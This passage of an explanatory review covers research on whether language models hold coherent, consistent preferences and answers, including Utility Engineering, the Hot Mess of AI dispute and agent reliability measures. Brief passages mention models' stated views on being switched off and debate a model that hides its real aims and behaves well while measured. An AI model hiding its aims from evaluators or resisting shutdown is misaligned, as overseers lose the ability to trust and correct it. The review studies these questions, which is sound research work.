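- Transitivity: if the model prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z.

A preference cycle violates transitivity. Suppose a model prefers a kayak to a coffee mug, the mug to $10, and $10 to the kayak. No ranking fits these preferences, because the model prefers one of the others to whichever outcome is ranked first.

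Some sets of three choices cannot reveal a cycle. If a model prefers both the kayak and the $10 to the mug, either choice between the kayak and the $10 is consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore scores transitivity only when the first two choices imply the third. If a model chooses at random, its first two choices imply the third half the time, and its third choice contradicts them in half of those cases, so 25 percent of all triples are cycles.

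When a model's preferences over a list of outcomes are complete and transitive, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the model always prefers the higher number. Real choices vary between attempts, so Mazeika and colleagues let each utility vary too. They give every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predict how often the model will choose x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

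Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the average is 1 for x and 0 for the other outcome, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in about 84 percent of attempts, which is Φ(1).

To avoid testing all 124,750 pairs, the researchers fitted the utilities to about 9,000, mostly ones that looked close. They then checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's majority choice on other, randomly chosen pairs. If the choices contained many cycles, no set of utilities could predict them well.

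### What rose with capability

The main text reports results for 23 models, while the appendix lists 33. They range from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. MMLU measures capability, although the paper describes the correlation as a trend with scale.

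For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a program that answered A or B at random:

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices that the utilities predicted | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

The first measure stands in only loosely for completeness, because a model that is indifferent between two outcomes also satisfies the definition of completeness. Random answers score above 50 percent on this measure because a set of 20 seldom splits exactly ten to ten.

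GPT-4o clearly had fewer cycles than the random program, but the actual frequency is uncertain. According to the paper's text, the probability of a cycle falls below 1 percent in the largest models. But GPT-4o's reported value, which is a logarithm, corresponds to 2.5 percent if the base is 10 and 20 percent if the logarithm is natural. The random program's value corresponds to 33 or 62 percent, respectively, when it should be near 25.

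Three further tests required more than a stable ranking. The first used lotteries. If a model gives $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, it should value an even chance of either at 0.5. The second tested whether a model values steps that lead to good results, such as working hard when this makes a promotion likely. The third tested whether models choose the option with the highest utility when they answer open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

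| Measure | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities | 0.76 |
| Error in valuing lotteries | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing steps towards a result | −0.56 |
| Open answers that matched the highest utility | 0.87 |

All four improved with capability. When the researchers made the steps unrealistic, so that hard work lowered the chance of promotion, the errors were much larger and no longer fell with capability. The models therefore seem to have used what they knew about causes. On the open questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility only just over 60 percent of the time.

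### Understanding the options

The choices have no right answers, but a model still has to understand them to choose consistently. Most people would choose a coffee mug over an asteroid strike, and a model that has learned this from text will put them in the same order every time. A weak model that misreads the options will order them inconsistently. Random pairs from such a varied list include many easy choices like this one, so 92 percent is probably higher than GPT-4o's consistency on close decisions.

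Weak preferences also lower the score, even if they never contradict one another. Suppose a model has a perfect ranking but chooses the better outcome only 60 percent of the time. In about 13 percent of pairs, it will by chance choose the worse outcome in most of its 20 answers, and in another 12 percent its answers will split evenly. Some of the apparent rise in coherence may therefore come from models choosing more decisively.

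Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also had more similar utilities. They suggest that the models learned these utilities from overlapping training text. If so, much of the agreement may come from shared defaults, as with the number sequences. Using one model's utilities to predict another's choices would test this.

### Answers that follow the option order

When asked to choose between two outcomes, GPT-4o sometimes chose whichever was labeled A. It did this with $3,000 and a car, for example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B in such cases. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Their evidence is that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000.

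They therefore averaged over the two orders, so that a model that always answers "A" counts as evenly split between the outcomes. This made the fitted utilities more accurate across a wide range of models. They also found fewer order effects in larger models, though even the strongest still showed some.

The car example supports their reading, because order mattered only when the two options were close in value. The better fit is weaker evidence. A bias towards the letter A would also determine close choices but not clear ones. Averaging would cancel that bias too, so the fit would improve whether or not the model was indifferent.

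Averaging also hides the kind of inconsistency that Bartsch and colleagues measured. In separate conversations, GPT-4o preferred the money to the car when the options were in one order, and the car to the money when they were in the other. Someone who asks only once can't tell that swapping the order would have changed the answer.

### When the model can decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. They acknowledge that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

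Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the forced choice had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, where every point favoured one country or the other, and on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on the four-point scale, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

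This is strong evidence that the ranking does not describe what GPT-4o values when it can answer freely. It is not evidence that GPT-4o's preferences are incoherent, since a model that is indifferent between all countries satisfies completeness and transitivity, though only trivially, like the imaginary model that replies "7" to every question. The forced answers do not look random either, because Khan and colleagues reproduced the general finding that GPT-4o favours some countries, using a different prompt and simple averages instead of fitted utilities. One possible explanation is that the model learned both a slight tendency to favour some countries and a rule that all lives count equally, and the neutral option lets it follow the rule.

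The test covered only one model and one sensitive subject, so it doesn't show whether the wider trend across 23 models would hold if they were offered a neutral option. A model might choose the neutral option when comparing lives but still prefer a kayak to a coffee mug.

### Changes of format

Khan and colleagues also asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 questions from international opinion polls, with small changes to the format. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between human answers from different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

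In another test, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The researchers varied the rating scale, the model's role, whether it rated letters singly or in pairs, and whether it explained its reasoning before giving a rating. Asking for an explanation first had the largest effect of all on letters that stressed the long or the short term, but almost none on letters that differed in their attitude to authority. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since thinking about a letter can change one's opinion of it, whereas reversing the rating scale gives no reason to change it.

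Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, replaced A and B with other labels, and put the question after long passages of unrelated computer code. The fitted utilities correlated highly across all these versions, and the correlation across different temperatures was above 0.99.

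The two sets of results can both be right. With 500 outcomes that range from a global disaster to a large gift, a correlation stays high as long as the extremes stay in place, even if many close choices change. The questions about values and cover letters offer fewer extremes, so small shifts matter more. The checks covered only two related models, both from OpenAI, so they can't show that robustness rises with capability.

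### One ranking or several

Fitting one utility to each outcome assumes that all the variation in a model's choices is noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may instead switch between several rankings. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
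|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose a model answers each time from one of three equally likely rankings: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. Each ranking is transitive, but over many attempts the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These preferences form a cycle, as can also happen when groups of people vote. A model could acquire several rankings from training text written by people with different beliefs, as in Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia.

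Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four tasks of 50 items each. The models compared jokes, chose whom a runaway car should hit, and judged which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers then checked whether the choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. This requires that if a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it chooses x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices.

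Almost every combination of model and task broke this condition by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the prompt and the option order fixed, so averaging over different prompts did not cause them. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

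Breaking the condition does not by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues, because *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, whereas Chawla and colleagues assume that the noise is the same for every item. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then predicts that the language model chooses B over C 84 percent of the time but A over C only 75 percent, even though a single ranking puts A first. A true cycle, like the one with the athlete, is stronger evidence against them because no choice of variances can produce it.

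*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a simpler condition, in a looser and a stricter version. The looser version requires a model's choices to agree with one ranking at least half of the time on every pair, and the stricter version requires at least 90 percent. The looser version is enough for a claim about the model's overall tendencies, but someone who gets a single answer needs the stricter one.

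Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model effectively used. Two families include an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one:

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97 | 1.11 |

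The estimates for Qwen 2.5 on whom to sacrifice and for Qwen 3.6 on half-lives are unreliable because the fitting procedure did not converge properly. The newer model used clearly fewer rankings in four of the eight comparisons, but two of those four were factual, where knowing the answers would be enough to produce a single ranking. On jokes, the older Gemma used one ranking and the newer one used about three. These results only weakly support the idea that more capable models have more unified preferences. Human answers to the questions about sacrifice were not unified either. About 2.6 rankings described them best, although they came from many people and not from one person asked repeatedly.

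### Newer models and choices with consequences

The high fit also appears in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and topic. The models also passed transitivity checks.

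Among these models, size made little difference. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 93.6 percent, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4. The scores may have reached a ceiling, since even a small recent model can put such outcomes in a stable order. If so, the trend in *Utility Engineering* may mostly reflect the difference between models that can do the task and older, smaller ones that can't. The survey *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes a 2025 study of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to wait longer in return for a discount, in which smaller and older models also had less consistent preferences.

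A model may rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also used its rankings in experiments on behaviour, and concluded that the preferences failed to act as incentives. In *Utility Engineering*, more capable models more often named the option with the highest utility when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save. The two results seem to conflict, but the answers in *Utility Engineering* are still stated choices, and the model gives up nothing by making them. They show that preferences carry over from one question format to another, but not that a model will act on them.

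*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable dollar scale can reproduce the average numerical judgments that models give for a person after reading a description of that person's tastes. According to its title, the judgments are not self-consistent. A model with a stable ranking could still fail this test, because a ranking fixes only the order of the options, while a dollar scale also fixes the distances between them.

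### What post-training may have taught

Every model in *Utility Engineering* is a chat model and has therefore been through post-training, which certainly affects the preferences it expresses. More capable models were more opposed to outcomes that would give them coercive power, with a correlation of −0.64 between MMLU accuracy and support for such power. Developers teach their assistants not to seek to harm or control people, so this trend may simply reflect better training.

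Mazeika and colleagues showed that training can easily change the content of a model's preferences. They had a language model play small groups of American citizens with different backgrounds and vote on about 12,700 pairs of outcomes. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the votes on four-fifths of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

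Ordinary post-training has no objective that penalises cycles in a model's choices, but it could still produce coherence indirectly. RLHF commonly uses a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to give each response a single score. Those scores rank the responses to any one prompt. If responses that favour the same things, such as human welfare over money, score higher across many prompts, a model trained on those scores could learn a stable order of preferences without a direct reward for consistency.

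Mazeika and colleagues rightly warn against treating the reward model as the language model's own values, since it scores responses rather than states of the world. They attribute the similarity between models' preferences to overlapping training text, which would mean the preferences originate before post-training. But companies also train their assistants towards similar standards of conduct, which could make the preferences converge too.

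Testing base models would help separate these explanations. Researchers could read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, so a base model would not need to follow the instruction to reply with one letter. If the fit rose with capability among base models, text prediction would be enough to produce the trend. The fit might not rise, because larger base models scored lower on transitivity in the factual tests by Richardson and colleagues, although competition between words probably caused part of that fall. Researchers could also compare Olmo 3 at each stage of post-training.

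## Repeated attempts at the same task

Mazeika and colleagues treated variation between a model's repeated answers as noise around a stable preference. Two studies from 2026 measure such variation directly by giving the same model the same task many times. This tests a simpler kind of self-consistency than Bartsch and colleagues did when they checked whether answers to different questions match. However, most of the tasks in the 2026 studies take much longer than continuing a number sequence.

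*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines whether a model that fails keeps failing in the same way or fails differently each time. This matters for AI safety because a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that errs at random. The paper compares the danger from random errors to an industrial accident. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a database. It examines, among other things, whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed again.

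### Splitting error into bias and variance

An archer whose arrows all land to the left of the target has a large bias. One whose arrows scatter evenly around the target has a large variance. Hägele and colleagues apply the same distinction to a model's answers:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance is the average squared distance from its individual answers to their average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the random sampling and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

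error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model repeats all its mistakes exactly. A score of 1 means that its average answer is right and all its error comes from variation. The measure is easy to misread, because a model can vary less and still get a higher score. Suppose that a new version of a model improves on the old one as follows:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
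|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| New version | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 67% |

The variance has halved, but the ratio has risen because the bias fell even faster.

The link with self-consistency is clearest on multiple-choice questions when the Brier score measures the error. If a model picks option i in a share pᵢ of its attempts, the variance is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

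The sum in brackets is the agreement under sampling, so the variance is the chance that two attempts differ. In the example, two attempts would agree 80 percent of the time with the old version and 90 percent with the new one. Self-consistency has improved, although error-incoherence makes the model look worse. (The main results use a different distance between probability distributions, but Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with the Brier score.)

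The measure is also simple for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If the model passes a task with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. Over many tasks, it is the chance that a model that has failed a task would pass it on a second try. A model that passes each task 60 percent of the time scores 0.6, while one that always passes 60 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 0.

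### Longer reasoning and less repeatable mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with 30 attempts per question. They used these tests:

- GPQA and MMLU, the multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. The 30 attempts combined ten random sets of worked examples with three samples for each. The Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for every option, so they could express doubt instead of guessing.
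- SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs 500 reported faults in real software. Each task comes with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works.
- Questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being switched off, both with answer options and without.

They sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by how long a model reasoned about them or how many actions it took. Every model they tested had higher error-incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning. Among the Qwen3 models, size barely changed this pattern, although the larger models were more accurate. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

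The evidence from the safety questions is weaker than it looks. The published charts for the multiple-choice version include only sets of questions with noticeable trends, so they can't show how common such trends are.

A comment on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the finding obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes do not imply a larger share of varied ones. If a model had the same pass rate on every task in a group, its error-incoherence would equal that pass rate, so the two would fall together. In the observed results, lower pass rates go with higher error-incoherence.

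Difficulty could still explain the pattern, since models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the 30 attempts at each question at the median length. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, both on GPQA and on SWE-bench. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, so error-incoherence probably rose because the longer attempts agreed with one another less, rather than merely because bias fell.

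*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts this result but disputes what it shows about models. A short chain of reasoning may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them.

Alternatively, uncertainty may cause the long reasoning. A model that starts an attempt undecided may reason for longer and give a less predictable answer. In an experiment in the original paper, Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that makes a model reason for longer. Accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself made answers vary, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. Faghih and colleagues also found that long written reasoning made Qwen3 models more stable under rewording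 on most of their datasets. Long reasoning therefore seems to be more a sign of an unstable answer than a cause of it.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps because it lets models notice and correct errors. To look for evidence, they counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. They found no clear relationship between its frequency and error-incoherence on GPQA, while on MMLU more frequent use went with higher error-incoherence.

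### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on 5,700 MMLU questions. They grouped the questions by difficulty, which they measured by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, a trend the researchers call noisy.

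Results for Qwen3 on GPQA were similar. RobertM points out that in Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly only in the hardest group. In Llama 3, it did not rise even in the hardest group.

The rise on hard questions needs no special explanation. A model that nearly always gets a question wrong can't come to get it right nearly every time without passing through a stage where its answers vary. For a question with two options:

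| Chance of the right answer | Two attempts agree | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% |

As a model improves on a single question, its self-consistency first falls and then recovers, while its error-incoherence rises throughout. Self-consistency could therefore fall with capability on a test that is hard for all the models being compared, but rise on one that is easy for most of them.

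By the same arithmetic, error-incoherence should also have risen on each easy question, but it fell across the group as a whole. The remaining mistakes must have become concentrated on questions that the larger models always got wrong. Some of these mistakes may be real misconceptions, and others may come from errors in the answer key. The measure counts errors in the key as bias in the model because Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that the key is correct.

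Using the largest model to define difficulty may also have slightly biased the comparison against it. The hardest questions are those on which it reasoned longest, and longer reasoning tends to go with less stable answers. The bias is probably small, because reasoning lengths were correlated across model sizes. But the trend on the hardest questions is also small, so even a small bias could matter.

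### Small networks that imitate an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained their own networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of a function. Here, the best value was the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The training data came from 20,000 runs of a real optimiser. Each network learned to read a position, written as digits, and write the next step.

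They then let every network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, so early errors could lead it to positions where later steps went further wrong. Error-incoherence rose over the course of a run. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so larger networks ended their runs with higher error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

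This variance has a different meaning from the variance on GPQA because it is between runs from different starting points. The networks used greedy decoding, so repeating a run from the same starting point should give the same result. A network could score high on this measure and still be perfectly self-consistent, giving the same output to the same input every time. The experiment is informative about how errors build up over long sequences, but not about whether repeated attempts agree.

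### Averaging several attempts

Averaging reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 answers and found that the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group:

error with E attempts = bias² + variance / E

In the earlier example, the new version has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10. Averaging four attempts would halve its total error from 0.15 to 0.075 and reduce its error-incoherence from 67 to 33 percent. Averaging 32 attempts would reduce the error to 0.053, but no number of attempts could bring it below 0.05.

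This is the same principle as the majority vote that Wang, Wei and colleagues used to improve mathematics scores. It works well for questions but often not for agents, because if an agent has already deleted a file, nine other attempts that would have kept it can't restore it.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

RobertM objects mainly to the word "incoherent", which most people would take to mean that a model is confused and can't pursue a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* defines the word so that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever fails. RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best, and that the experiments don't support conclusions about AI systems far more capable than today's.

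The researchers partly agreed. One of them replied under the critique that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website uses the word "incoherence", while a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence their most robust finding, and describe the link between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

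Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author of the paper, apologised for the original blog post but defended the paper. He would find RobertM's imaginary model reassuring, because its rare failures would not add up to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. He and RobertM are answering different questions. The ratio describes what failures look like, but the risk also depends on how often they happen and how much harm they do.

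On model size, Sohl-Dickstein counts two settings out of three in which more intelligent systems had clearly higher error-incoherence. One is the optimiser experiment. The other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 machine learning models, animals, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. But the survey measured opinions, and the optimiser experiment measured differences between starting points. Only the third setting, the Qwen3 models on MMLU, involved repeated attempts by language models at the same questions, and Sohl-Dickstein calls its result mixed. The evidence better supports his more cautious conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent.

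They also disagree about a model that hides its real aims. RobertM argues that such a model would behave well while anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that its failures would count as bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the tests include the situations where it fails.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that they combine problems with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or follow the wrong values. The post predicts that lost instructions account for most of the variation in long tasks. It doesn't report a test of this, but one could repeat the instruction just before the decisive step and see whether the mistake disappears.

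### Five runs of each task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and run code. Tau-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to customers and changes bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

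Every agent attempted every task five times. If p is its success rate on one task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)²:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The overall score is the average over all tasks. Five failures get the same score as five successes, because the measure is meant to be separate from capability. The score is closely related to the agreement between two runs, which is p² + (1 − p)². Correcting this agreement for a chance rate of one half, with the formula that Mancoridis and Hitzig used, gives (2p − 1)².

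With only five runs, the score is somewhat too high. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because it would sometimes get the same result in four or five runs by chance.

The version published at the ICML conference corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so scores quoted from that preprint may be wrong. The text seems to be only partly updated, since an appendix still describes dividing by the greatest variance possible at the agent's accuracy, while the formula divides by 0.25, the greatest variance possible at any accuracy.

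Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better than older ones on both benchmarks. An agent that can solve a task therefore often fails when it tries again. Researchers describe this gap by comparing pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success on every task has a pass@5 of 99 percent and a pass^5 of 8 percent. If it always succeeded on the same 60 percent of tasks and always failed the rest, both would be 60 percent.

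Over repeated runs, the agents chose similar types of action but took them in different orders. The amount of computation they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues also combined their measures into a general reliability score, which improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. It rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency makes up one ninth of this score. The rest covers other properties, such as whether an agent copes with errors in its tools and whether its stated confidence is accurate. The findings on outcome consistency are therefore better evidence about self-consistency than the general score is.

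### Why a small model can look consistent

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, and so vary more from run to run.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A model that fails nearly every task is very consistent, like the smallest Qwen3 model that got none of the SimpleQA questions right. The average success rate alone sets a minimum for outcome consistency. The score is lowest when an agent has the same success rate a on every task, and it is then (2a − 1)²:

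| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.64 |

An agent that succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts can't have a consistency score below 0.64, but one that succeeds on half of them could score anything from 0 to 1. An agent's score could therefore fall as it becomes more capable, without any change in how it works. The measure depends on accuracy more than its designers intended. It would be fairer to report how far each model scores above the minimum possible at its accuracy, or to compare only models with similar accuracy.

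The results by difficulty may have the same cause. Across GAIA's three levels, consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easiest to the hardest, though one might expect it to be lowest on the middle level, where success is most uncertain. This could happen if weak agents passed easy tasks only some of the time and always failed hard ones, while strong agents always passed easy tasks and passed hard ones only some of the time.

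Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability makes reliability redundant only at 100 percent accuracy, where an agent is also perfectly consistent. Current agents are far from that, and researchers keep designing harder tasks. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may always fail the same tasks, so its users can learn to avoid those tasks, while the other fails unpredictably. The argument is convincing, and it also shows why two agents need similar accuracy before a difference in their consistency means much.

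The study offers some indirect evidence about training. Safety and the accuracy of stated confidence improved noticeably in recent models, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for these deliberately, although they can't confirm it. Consistency improved little, which suggests that developers either didn't target it or found it harder to improve. If consistency on long tasks came automatically with capability, it should have risen more clearly over the two years in which models became much more capable.

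### Different answers at temperature zero

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Even at that setting, an agent can still act differently from one run to the next when given the same prompt and the same tool responses. This is partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result.

Computers round the result of every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model performs billions of such additions.

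The order of these additions can change between runs. A provider's server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The way the hardware schedules its calculations can also vary. As a result, the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities. This usually doesn't affect the output. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can put the other one ahead, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

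Long outputs give this more chances to happen. If each token has a small chance ε of changing between two runs, the chance that at least one of L tokens changes is

1 − (1 − ε)^L

With an imaginary ε of one in 10,000:

| Length of output (tokens) | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Many such changes are harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym. But an agent that chooses a different search term can find different web pages and then act differently. Hägele and colleagues argue that variation generally accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that agents often can't undo what they have done.

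These tests had other sources of variation besides rounding. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so Rabanser and colleagues left them at their providers' default settings. Some of the variation in those models may therefore come from ordinary sampling, though the reasoning models were still more reliable overall than the models without reasoning. On GAIA, web pages may also have changed between runs. The published scores therefore combine variation in the model with variation in its surroundings. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents may be even less consistent in normal use, where developers often choose a higher temperature to improve accuracy.

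Tests that use greedy decoding and ask for one short answer avoid nearly all of this variation. In the number-sequence experiment, each answer was a single number or a one-line function, so a tiny difference in probabilities had few opportunities to change it. An agent could pass that test on every sequence and still book the right flight in only three out of five attempts.
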